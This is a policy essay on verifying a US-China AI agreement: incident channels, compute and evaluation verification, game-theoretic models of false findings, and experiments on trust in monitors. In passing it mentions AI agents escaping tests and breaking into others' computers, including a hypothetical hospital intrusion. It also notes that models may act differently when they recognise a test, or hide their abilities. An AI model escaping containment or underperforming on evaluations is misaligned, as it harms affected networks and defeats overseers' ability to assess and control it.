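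Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. The American advisory gave Moonshot no comparable chance to see the evidence and answer it.

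Because OpenAI and Anthropic reported the incidents themselves, they will probably dispute how the law applies more than what happened. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. The Commission might answer that a test is no longer just research when the agents break into somebody else's computers.

This procedure works because the Commission can keep a company out of a large market. The Commission has no such power over the US or Chinese government, and either government could accuse it of protecting European competitors.

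### What the incident channel could clarify

It is unclear what the United States and China have agreed about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 and announced the next day that they had agreed on an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. But when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the proposal in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). As of mid-November, public statements did not cover who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*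 (2026).

Suppose that an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital network. If the two governments had a working hotline, the US could tell China when the agent escaped, which computers it was using and how to block it. Chinese engineers could check much of this against their own records. A warning sent before the hospital noticed anything would be good evidence of an accident, because an attacker would be unlikely to send one. An explanation sent after China complained would be much weaker evidence.

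Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose limiting the channel to technical facts and keeping attribution and intelligence out of it. The channel therefore could not settle who was responsible for an incident or whether a government had acted deliberately. It would also exclude disputes over distillation and smuggled chips, and any suspicion of a secret training run. These limits might help the channel survive, since a forum for accusations would be the first thing to close in a crisis. Calls on the existing hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001.

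Governments can also share only what they know. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. If OpenAI told Washington about an escaped agent a week late, Beijing might see the delay as a cover-up. The line would then have led to a new accusation, that Washington had failed to give a warning. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding joint reviews after each incident, where the American side could show when it learned of the escape.

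### Whether AI commitments can be verified

At the Shenzhen meeting where Trump rejected global regulation, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but Beijing's support for safety has conditions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering". An account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that safety rules worked on its own companies, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

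David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks an agreement would be foolish because nobody could check whether China was keeping it. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," Sacks told Fox News. He is right about some commitments. Inspectors could not tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow its research, because they cannot observe what its staff think about. But they can count the chips in a declared building, and Harack and colleagues expect inspectors could eventually verify what those chips compute.

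A single intercepted message can prove a violation, even where years of inspections might not prove compliance. Washington can therefore make a well-documented accusation against China without contradicting its position that it cannot verify Chinese promises. But a lack of verification is not evidence of cheating, though US officials treated it as such with Soviet nuclear tests in 1988.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University replies that Cold War arms control also went ahead without trust. Dong (2026), *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, proposes that Chinese, American and other scientists develop the tests together. Dong explains that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that a Chinese pledge no outsider can check gives Washington little reassurance.

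### Grounds for disputing an AI verdict

Joint development would help, but a losing party could still find reasons to reject a verdict. The same chips can do permitted and prohibited work, and it can be hard to tell which they are doing even as it happens. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model generates many answers and learns from those that score well. Generating the answers takes up much of the training time, and the chips do the same work then as when they serve customers. If an operator attributed a busy month to its users and a rival attributed it to secret training, the same power readings might fit both explanations.

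A model's ability can also create suspicion. Suppose a state declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold in the running case, and the model performs as well as others that needed 10^26. A rival might call this proof of a hidden run, but the developer may have used better methods or trained the model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation. Even if the developer fully disclosed the distillation, that would not settle whether the state had complied unless the agreement specified whether the operations used to produce those outputs count toward the threshold.

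Rules about what models can do would depend on tests, and testing requires judgement. NIST notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, software tools and token limits differ. DeepSeek V4 scored 74% in NIST's test. If an agreement had banned the release of models that score above 75%, NIST would have cleared DeepSeek, while a laboratory that allowed more tokens might have found a violation. Dong adds that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An accuser could therefore claim that a model with a low score was hiding its abilities, and the developer would struggle to prove otherwise.

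The people best qualified to judge accusations over AI often work for AI companies or used to. Xiao writes that governments have the authority to act, but companies, universities and specialist groups have most of the expertise. Independent evaluators do not fully close this gap because, as the Associated Press points out, AI companies can limit their access or stop using them. An agreement could bar experts from cases that involve their former employers, but that would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

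Even within one country, an expert's former employer can disqualify them. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of the American testing centre. Transformer reported that the reasons included the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If Washington would not accept a former Anthropic researcher as head of its own centre, Beijing would hardly accept one as a judge of whether Moonshot had copied Anthropic's model.

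## How false findings weaken the incentive to comply

A false finding harms the accused state and matters to every other government still deciding whether to keep the agreement. Each government compares the outcomes it expects from complying and from cheating. Better detection makes cheating less attractive, but false findings cancel part of that gain by making compliance less attractive too.

Economists worked this out for courts. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the standard model, which builds on a 1986 paper by Ivan Png. Let a be the probability that a court punishes an innocent person, b the probability that it acquits a guilty one, g the gain from the crime and f the penalty. A criminal can expect g − (1 − b)f and an honest person −af, so honesty pays if:

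(1 − a − b) × f > g

The two errors enter the formula in the same way, so raising a by one percentage point weakens deterrence exactly as much as raising b by one point.

This affects where a monitoring body should set its alarm, because a stricter alarm can catch more cheats and still deter less. In the earlier example of unexplained chip-hours, an alarm at 34.5 million flagged 6.7% of honest sites and missed 6.7% of hidden runs. If every alarm led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be at least 1 / (1 − 0.134) = 1.15 times the gain from cheating to deter it. An alarm at 23 million would miss only 2.3% of hidden runs but flag 16% of honest sites, so the penalty would have to be at least 1.22 times the gain.

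False findings do not always weaken the incentive to comply. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Isaac Ehrlich's argument that wrongful convictions can strengthen deterrence if would-be criminals mistake them for correct ones. They also cite Henrik Lando, who argues that mistakes about identity do not weaken deterrence. If the police arrest the wrong man for a burglary, he ran that risk whether or not he was a burglar, so it gave him no reason to become one. Lando's argument might apply if an AI agent attacked a hospital and investigators blamed the wrong government. It does not apply to a false finding about a secret training run that never took place, because a state faces that risk only if it complies.

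### Inspection games

Game theorists study such choices as inspection games. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, defines them as models in which an inspector checks whether another party follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations or, failing that, to detect them quickly and with high probability. Avenhaus and Canty, in *Compliance Quantified*, combine this approach with statistics to work out how inspectors should check what states report under arms control and environmental agreements.

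In the chapter *Inspector Leadership*, Avenhaus and Canty argue that inspectors and inspectees both want to avoid false alarms, and that inspectees obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. They therefore object to treating inspection as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asks when an arms control agreement can last if detection is imperfect and no third party enforces it. One of the paper's paradoxes is that states use better verification technology less often. To illustrate, suppose a state gains 2 points if it cheats successfully and loses 6 if inspectors catch it, and that an inspection catches half of all violations. If inspectors come with probability q, cheating yields 2 − 8 × 0.5q points on average, so they need to come half the time to reduce the average gain to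 zero. With instruments that catch every violation, they need to come only a quarter of the time.

False findings have the opposite effect. If the original inspection also wrongly condemns a compliant state with probability a, with the same 6-point penalty, compliance is worth −6aq. To deter cheating, inspectors then have to come with probability 2 / (4 − 6a), which is 59% at a = 10% and 91% at a = 30%. If a exceeds one third, the state will cheat even if they come every time. Extra inspections are also a poor remedy for an honest state, since each one could wrongly condemn it.

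In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) criticises analysts who rate a system by its detection rate alone. In 1979, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which "high confidence" meant a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation. A government could score 100% on that scale by always announcing a violation, but O'Neill notes that the treaty would then collapse.

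O'Neill also shows that better verification can make a government less sure that an alarm is correct. Suppose a weak system detects 60% of violations and flags 5% of compliant cases, and the government's rival cheats 20% of the time. An alarm is then 75% likely to be correct. A better system detects 90%, flags 3%, and deters the rival so well that it cheats only 2% of the time. The agreement is working better, but only 38% of alarms are now correct because violations are so rare.

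### Why repeated cooperation needs tolerance

An AI agreement would have to last for years, and over that time even rare errors add up. Suppose that two states always comply, but each has a 5% chance of a false finding every year, and the first finding ends the agreement for good. The agreement then has about a 90% chance of surviving one year (0.95 × 0.95) and a 36% chance of surviving ten. If a finding only suspends the agreement for a year, the agreement is in force 91% of the time.

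The two states could avoid these interruptions by ignoring findings, but then each would gain by cheating. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed the same problem in 1984 for cartels whose members can see the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price may be due to a member secretly selling too much, or only to weak demand. In their model, a low enough price sets off a price war of limited length. No member ever cheats, so every price war punishes firms that kept to the agreement. The members fight it anyway, because otherwise each would have a reason to cheat.

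How long a suspension must last to deter cheating depends on how often monitors miss violations and how often they report false ones. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain worth one year of cooperation. Cheating also raises the chance of a suspension from a, the chance of a false finding, to p, the chance of detection. Ignoring discounting and later findings, a suspension of k years deters cheating if (p − a) × k is at least 1. If p is 50% and a is 5%, the suspension has to last about 2.2 years.

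Now suppose that states suspend cooperation only if a second, independent check confirms the first finding. The chance of detection falls to 25% and the chance of a false finding to 0.25%, so the suspension has to last about four years to deter violations as well as the quicker rule does. Even with the longer suspension, a compliant state loses an average of only 0.01 years of cooperation per year, compared with 0.11 under the quicker rule. The advantage shrinks if the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

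States would face two obstacles in copying the cartels. An innocent state may see the suspension as a breach and retaliate, which can start a cycle of retaliation that neither side wanted. A suspension is also hard to undo in AI, because a state that trains a more capable model during the suspension keeps it afterwards. States might need reversible penalties, such as trade restrictions.

### Gan's agreement game

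Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following AI power that agree to pause the development of more capable AI for 36 months. Each can keep the pause or secretly advance, with these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| State advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The numbers come from illustrative assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, undetected cheating 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and a race 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states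 race.

With monitoring, a cheat may be found out in time for the other state to resume development, and the result is a race. Call the payoffs C for mutual restraint, T for undetected cheating and R for a race, and let p be the probability of detection. Cheating does not pay if pR + (1 − p)T is no more than C, so:

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32%

This is a surprisingly low bar. At that level, a cheat still succeeds 68% of the time, and Gan points out that a government that wants a lower risk needs more monitoring than deterrence requires.

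The bar becomes harder to reach as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's calibration, catching up takes 12 months if cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. Inspectors therefore have less time to find the violation and need more intensive monitoring. Each state will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement (2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5), and the cost exceeds this gain after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold through month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

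More closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Adding false findings to the game

Gan assumes that every finding is true. The following extension, which is not in Gan's paper, drops that assumption. Let a be the probability that the monitoring body falsely finds a compliant state in violation and a race follows. Compliance is then worth C − a(C − R) instead of C, and deterrence requires:

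p ≥ (T − C + a(C − R)) / (T − R)

The value of the agreement falls too, so each state will pay at most (1 − a) × 1.5 for monitoring. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the results are:

| Chance of a false finding | Detection needed | Most each state will pay | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 1.50 | month 18.9 |
| 10% | 39% | 1.35 | about month 8 |
| 30% | 52% | 1.05 | cannot start |

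False findings increase the amount of monitoring that states need and reduce what they are willing to spend on it. When the chance of a false finding is 30%, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each state 1.66 from the first day, but neither would pay more than 1.05. The agreement cannot start once that chance passes about 16%. Even a 10% chance cuts the life of the agreement by more than half, whereas Coe and Vaynman expected a modest rate of false alarms to make little difference to their own model of arms control.

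In this game, each extra percentage point of false findings requires only 0.68 points more detection to offset it, compared with a full point in the court model. This is because a finding lowers a cheating state's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, but a compliant state's only from 2.5 to 1.0. The calculation leaves out false findings against the rival. These would start a race whether or not the first state cheats, so they would not change the detection needed, but they would further reduce what each state would pay.

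The two rates are also separate in the table, although a body that investigates more will probably make more mistakes. If false findings arrive at half the rate of true ones, the states need twice as much monitoring as in Gan's version. Detection then has to reach 54%, and a compliant state has a 32% chance of a false finding.

If findings can be false, governments also have less reason to act on them. In Gan's game, a state that learns of cheating does better to resume development, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But if the finding is false, waiting preserves mutual restraint, which is worth 2.5. So resuming is better only if the government is at least 79% sure that the finding is true. If monitoring detects 32% of violations and falsely condemns 5% of compliant states, a government would be that sure after a finding only if it had already put the chance of cheating at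 37% or more.

A government that trusts its rival enough to sign would therefore often prefer to wait before responding to a finding, and a rival who expects this can cheat more safely. One answer is to commit to a response in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows how an inspector can take the lead by announcing a strategy and committing to it. But a government that commits to racing whenever there is a finding will also race when the finding is false.

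These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control, and other assumptions can change the result completely. In a harsher scenario in the same paper, a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than respond, even to a true finding, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

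### Experiments on wrongful punishment

Several experiments have tested whether people respond to false findings as these models predict. Rizzolli and Stanca had 192 undergraduates in Milan decide whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves paid a €10 fine if caught. In the first study, with 48 students, 29.2% stole when the system made no errors. The share rose to 81.3% when thieves had a 50% chance of escaping the fine, and to 86.5% when honest students instead had a 50% chance of having to pay it. In the second study, 144 other students each made a single choice, and 75.0% stole when thieves could escape the fine, compared with 91.7% when honest students could be fined.

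Wrongful fines therefore did more harm than missed thefts, although the difference in the first study was only marginally significant. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute this difference to risk aversion. An honest student who started with €10 and paid a wrongful fine had nothing left, and people tend to value their last €10 more than an extra €10. When the researchers changed the starting sums to remove this effect, the difference disappeared. They found no sign that students objected to wrongful punishment for its own sake.

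The experiment's design probably makes deterrence look more fragile than it is. The fine only equalled the sum stolen, so any error made theft profitable on average. With a fine of €30 and the same error rates, honest students would still have been better off on average than those who stole.

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, found no such difference in a test of cooperation in groups. They put 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen into groups of five and gave each student 20 points. Each point put into a common pot gave every member 0.3 points, so the group gained from contributions even though each student did better by holding back. Students were fined 60% or 80% of the points they kept. Some rounds had a 25% or 50% chance of an error, in which a student was charged either the full fine regardless of their contribution or no fine, depending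 on the round.

With an accurate 80% fine, a student who contributed a point gave up that point but got back 0.3 and avoided a fine of 0.8, for a net gain of 0.1. A 25% chance of wrongful fines, or of missed ones, reduced the expected saving to 0.6 and turned the gain into a loss of 0.1. Contributions were 23% to 42% lower than under accurate fines. The two errors reduced contributions by about the same amount, except when the higher fine was combined with the higher error rate. In that case, students contributed 1.7 points less under wrongful fines than under missed ones. Markussen and colleagues still concluded in the version published in 2016 that the effects are symmetric.

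The students did judge wrongful fines more harshly, with 58% calling them unfair or very unfair, compared with 45% for missed fines. They were willing to pay to have missed fines instead of wrongful ones, but offered no more than the money they could expect to save. In nearly every version of the experiment, students also earned less under error-prone fines than they had with no fines at all, so a bad enough system of sanctions can be worse than none.

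Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied what happens when the players do the punishing themselves, over many rounds. They had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a student kept 20 tokens or gave them all to the group, which paid every member 10 points. In half of the groups, the public record showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10% of the time. Some groups could not punish. In others, a student could spend a point to take 3 points from another member, or 6 points with the strong version. These were the average earnings per round after the costs of punishment:

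| Punishment | Accurate records | 10% of contributions misrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Ordinary | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 25.45 | 23.48 |

When records were accurate, groups of students earned more under more severe punishment. When records were false, they earned least under ordinary punishment, and about as much under strong punishment as under none. The loss from ordinary punishment is statistically significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison of group averages. Ambrus and Greiner nevertheless report a significant loss in the abstract of their published 2012 article.

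This was partly because contributors who had just been punished were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when their own record had been wrong, perhaps because they could see why the others had punished them.

It may help if the group decides on punishment together. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that democratic punishment led to more cooperation and higher earnings, even when records of contributions were imperfect, mainly because it curbed punishment of people who had contributed. This gives some support to letting several governments, instead of the accuser alone, decide how to respond to a finding. However, governments, unlike students in a laboratory, have alliances that affect how they vote.

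### Whether wrongful punishment does more harm

Wrongful punishment did more harm than missed violations in the Milan experiment, but mostly did not in the Copenhagen one. The Sydney experiment cannot compare the two errors, because its records never made a non-contributor look like a contributor. The Milan and Copenhagen findings are closer than they look, since neither Rizzolli and Stanca nor Markussen and colleagues found that people react to injustice beyond the money they lose. They differ on whether risk aversion makes wrongful punishment more harmful, which probably depends on how much people stand to lose. In the one Copenhagen treatment where wrongful fines did more harm, both the fine and the error rate were at their highest.

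An earlier experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber suggests another way the two errors can differ. As Markussen and colleagues describe it, one student in each group saw imperfect information about the others and decided whom to punish. Contributions fell faster when the errors made contributors look guilty, because the students in charge then punished less often. Governments that had learned to distrust a monitoring body's findings might likewise stop acting on them, which would make cheating safer.

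If risk aversion is the main reason for the difference, wrongful punishment could do relatively more harm among states, because they have far more to lose than a student with €10. But a government has no fixed attitude to risk. Its decisions come out of arguments among ministries, armed forces and companies, and a leader might take a large gamble to avoid looking weak.

The students also knew the exact error rates, which ranged from 10% to 50%, while nobody knows the rate for an AI inspectorate. They could not appeal, negotiate or hide evidence. Most importantly, they could not refuse to take part, so the experiments cannot measure how many governments would stay out for fear of a false finding. In Gan's game, states can refuse to pay for the monitoring, and the agreement often fails for that reason.

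The experiments also can't show how a state reacts after being falsely accused. In the Sydney experiment, contributors who were punished often gave less in the next round, but China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention less than four years after the fruitless search of the *Yinhe*. A government that leaves a treaty gives up the right to inspect its rivals, a much greater loss than a student faces for withholding 20 tokens.

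## How false findings change trust in a monitoring body

A government can stop believing the inspectors without leaving the agreement. It may then ignore their findings, withhold intelligence and allow only the access that the agreement requires. How much trust a monitoring body loses after a false finding depends partly on what people think caused the error.

Observers can trust a monitoring body's competence, its impartiality and its discretion with secrets, and they can lose one kind of trust while keeping the others. Inspectors who condemn a compliant state because of a miscalibrated power meter show poor competence. The same mistake looks like bias if the body had earlier let another state explain away a similar reading. UNSCOM lost much of its reputation over discretion, because American intelligence had used its inspections in Iraq for spying, and accurate reports would not have prevented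 that loss.

It is often hard to tell incompetence from bias. Suppose two blocs of equal size have joined an AI agreement and a careless monitoring body makes three false findings at random. There is a one in four chance that all three will be against the same bloc. If they are, that bloc's members will suspect prejudice, and the record will be too short to show whether they are right.

Governments, publics and inspected companies have different reasons to trust a monitoring body. Governments see more of the evidence than anyone else, and they can believe a report in private while rejecting it in public. Citizens mostly depend on what politicians and journalists tell them. Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues (2021), in *The elite–citizen gap in international organization legitimacy*, found that elites and ordinary citizens differ in how legitimate they consider the same organisations, so an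 opinion poll is a poor guide to what diplomats think. AI companies probably care most about discretion, because inspectors could learn about their customers and training methods. A company that sees inspectors mistake a competitor's incomplete logs for evidence of a secret training run may also volunteer less information, which would make further mistakes more likely.

### One false finding and twelve clean reviews

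Bayes' rule, which the formula for alarms used earlier, also shows how a mistake should change an observer's opinion of the body. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a body is careful and otherwise suspects that it is biased. When a careful body reviews a compliant state, it makes a false finding 2% of the time, and a biased body does so 20% of the time. Then the body condemns a state, and everybody learns that the state had complied. The observer's confidence that the body is careful falls to:

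(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.016 / 0.056 = 29%

When the body correctly clears a compliant state, the observer's confidence in it rises only slightly, because even a biased body gets 80% of these cases right. Each correct clearance multiplies the odds that the body is careful by 0.98 / 0.80, or 1.225, whereas the false finding divided them by 10. The observer needs twelve correct clearances to return to 80% confidence, since eleven multiply the odds by 9.3 and twelve by 11.4.

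The same false finding leaves observers with different starting opinions in very different places.

| Confidence before the false finding | Confidence after it | Clean reviews needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 0 |
| 80% | 29% | 5 |
| 50% | 9% | 12 |
| 20% | 2% | 19 |

An ally who began 95% confident that the body is careful still thinks it probably is, while a rival who began at 50% now has little confidence that it is. Each needs twelve clean reviews to return to their starting level of trust, but the rival may leave the agreement long before then.

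The number of clean reviews needed to restore confidence also depends on how severe the suspected bias is. If a biased body made false findings in half of its reviews, one such finding would cut confidence from 80% to 14%, but five clean reviews would restore it, because a body that biased would be very unlikely to produce five in a row. If a biased body made false findings in only 6% of its reviews, confidence would fall only to 57%, but recovery would take 27 clean reviews, because even a mildly biased body produces clean reviews most of the time.

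Twelve reviews may also be too few, because an observer who suspects bias against China will learn little from clean reviews of Canada. If only one review in five concerns a country that the observer worries about, the body needs 60 reviews to produce twelve relevant ones. Outsiders also have to know that the reviews were clean, and a review that ends without a finding may have missed a violation.

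### A finding that nobody can check

Often nobody can establish whether a finding was false. Suppose that careful and biased bodies both catch 90% of real violations, but biased ones accuse innocent states more often. Suppose also that a body accuses a state of cheating and nobody can confirm whether it did. An observer who had thought the state 50% likely to be cheating now thinks this 94% likely, and is still 77% sure that the body is careful. An observer who had thought cheating only 5% likely now thinks it 46% likely, and is only 52% sure that the body is careful.

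The second observer loses a lot of confidence in the body even if the finding was correct, while the first loses very little even if it was false. A body can therefore lose trust by correctly accusing a state with many allies, and keep it after falsely accusing an unpopular one. In a long dispute, such as the one over the Douma attack in Syria, both camps can continue to react this way for years. If proof of the state's innocence appears, both observers' confidence in the body should drop to 29%.

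Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* and RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* both describe how Iran accused the IAEA of bias after the agency's finding of June 2025. Any accused government might make that charge, so it is poor evidence of how much trust the agency lost. The opinions of other countries would be better evidence.

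### Repeated false alarms

No study has measured how a false finding changes trust in an AI monitoring body, since no such body exists. There also seems to be no such experiment on nuclear or chemical weapons inspectors. The available evidence comes from other fields, and the most direct work on repeated errors is about weather forecasting.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid, and they risked a penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Some groups received more false alarms than others. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants, and false alarms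 had a moderate effect on their trust and on how often they followed the advice. The article also indicates that people responded better to warnings that gave the probability of freezing.

Data on real storms show a similar pattern. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornado casualties from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, other things being equal. Presumably some residents had stopped taking shelter, although casualty figures cannot show what people believed.

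Simmons said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons thinks the change has merit. These results suggest that an AI monitoring body should count lost trust among the drawbacks of a low alarm threshold.

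A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the real one. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The public still responds to American tornado warnings even though, according to the study, about 75% of them are false alarms.

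The findings may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Survey respondents can overstate how sensibly they behave, while casualties depend on many things besides trust, such as the time of day and how houses are built. Both findings could also be right if false alarms change the behaviour of only a small minority, who then account for many of the deaths.

The most useful lesson for monitoring is that people respond to the error rate they perceive, which can be far from the real one. One notorious false finding could do more damage than many minor false alarms that inspectors quietly resolve. The road salt experiment also gives some reason to state probabilities. Reporting an 80% chance of a violation, instead of announcing it as fact, tells the audience to expect some mistakes.

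Research on tornado warnings can tell us something about how false alarms affect trust in a monitoring body's competence, but almost nothing about trust in its impartiality or discretion. A party accused by a monitoring body can deny the finding, and people may suspect the body of bias against that party. Weather forecasters face neither problem. Everyone also knows by the next morning whether a tornado warning was right, whereas an accusation may remain in dispute.

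### The same accusation from a court and from a rival

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, study accusations against a party that people have opinions about. In their model, an observer remembers that a source has been right α times and wrong β times, and believes with probability π that the accused is guilty. After the source makes an accusation, the observer's belief becomes:

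P(guilty) = πα / (πα + (1 − π)β)

Suppose a source has been right 8 times and wrong twice, so an observer estimates its accuracy at 80%. The source then accuses a state. If the observer already thought the state was 90% likely to be guilty, that estimate rises to 97%, and the estimate of the source's accuracy rises to about 82%. If the observer had put the chance of guilt at 10%, that estimate rises to 31%, and the estimate of the source's accuracy falls to about 76%. An observer who expects the source to be wrong more often than right will instead think the accused less likely to be guilty than before, which Chaudoin and Lim call backlash.

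An experiment in October 2024 tested the model on 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read the same sentence with the International Criminal Court (ICC) as the accuser.

The ICC's accusation raised trust in the court by about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, while the identical American accusation lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points. The American accusation also made people slightly less likely to believe that Russia was guilty. The court's accusation had almost no average effect on that belief, but it moved two groups in opposite directions. Belief in guilt rose from about 62 to 65 among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, and fell from about 77 to 74 among those who distrusted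 the court and had thought Russia guilty.

The model does not explain why the accusation helped the court and hurt the United States. Respondents already trusted the court more, so by the model's logic they should have raised their opinion of it less. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people assumed the court had weighed evidence under a legal procedure, but did not test this.

If they are right, a monitoring body with a known procedure could make a serious charge with less damage to its reputation than a rival government would suffer. A government with a weak case would then have more reason to get the body to make the charge for it. But respondents heard only that an accusation existed, not that it later proved false, so the experiment does not measure how much trust the court would lose in that case.

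### Election observers

International election observers resemble AI inspectors more closely, because they enter a country by invitation, judge its conduct and often have to defend their report against its government.

Bush and Prather (2017), in *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility*, surveyed Tunisians in the week after the October 2014 parliamentary election. Interviewers told about 400 people what observers had praised and about 400 others what observers had criticised. A control group of about 200 heard nothing about observers. People who heard the praise rated the election's credibility 0.1 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who heard the criticism. The difference was only marginally significant, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

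Criticism had a large effect on voters for Ennahda, the main losing party, lowering their rating by 0.38 points. Supporters of the winning party did not change their minds. Bush and Prather could not tell whether Ennahda's voters were less sure of their opinion or welcomed a reason to doubt the result. Under an AI treaty, a report against one state might similarly convince those who already resented that state but not its friends.

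Whether the observers were American or Tunisian made no significant difference in this experiment. In a larger experiment in Tunisia, Bush and Prather found in *Who's There?* that observers can make an election more credible, but only if local people see them as both capable of detecting fraud and unbiased. In the same round of research, Tunisians gave observers from the Arab League more credit than American or Tunisian ones. An AI inspectorate may find it hard to seem both capable and unbiased. In Beijing, engineers from leading American companies would seem capable but biased, while inspectors from a neutral country with no AI industry might seem unbiased but lacking in expertise.

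These experiments measured trust in the election, and trust in the observers only indirectly. So did *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026), which tested what happens when a government tries to counter observers' criticism. The study described a disputed presidential election in Kenya to about 1,000 Kenyan citizens and about 200 current and former American foreign-policy officials. A critical report from observers lowered both groups' opinion of the election. In some versions of the scenario, the government then attacked the observers' credibility. In others, it cited praise from a "zombie" monitor, a friendly organisation that approves almost any election.

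Neither reply persuaded the Kenyans, but both partly restored the American officials' opinion of the election. Government rebuttals also reduced the officials' support for punishments such as suspending aid. The Kenyans may have been harder to persuade because they knew more about Kenyan politics, while the officials had only competing reports to go on. Foreign ministries judging an AI dispute would be in the officials' position, so an accused state could gain a lot by setting up a friendly inspectorate of its own. An innocent state could do the same to defend itself against a false finding.

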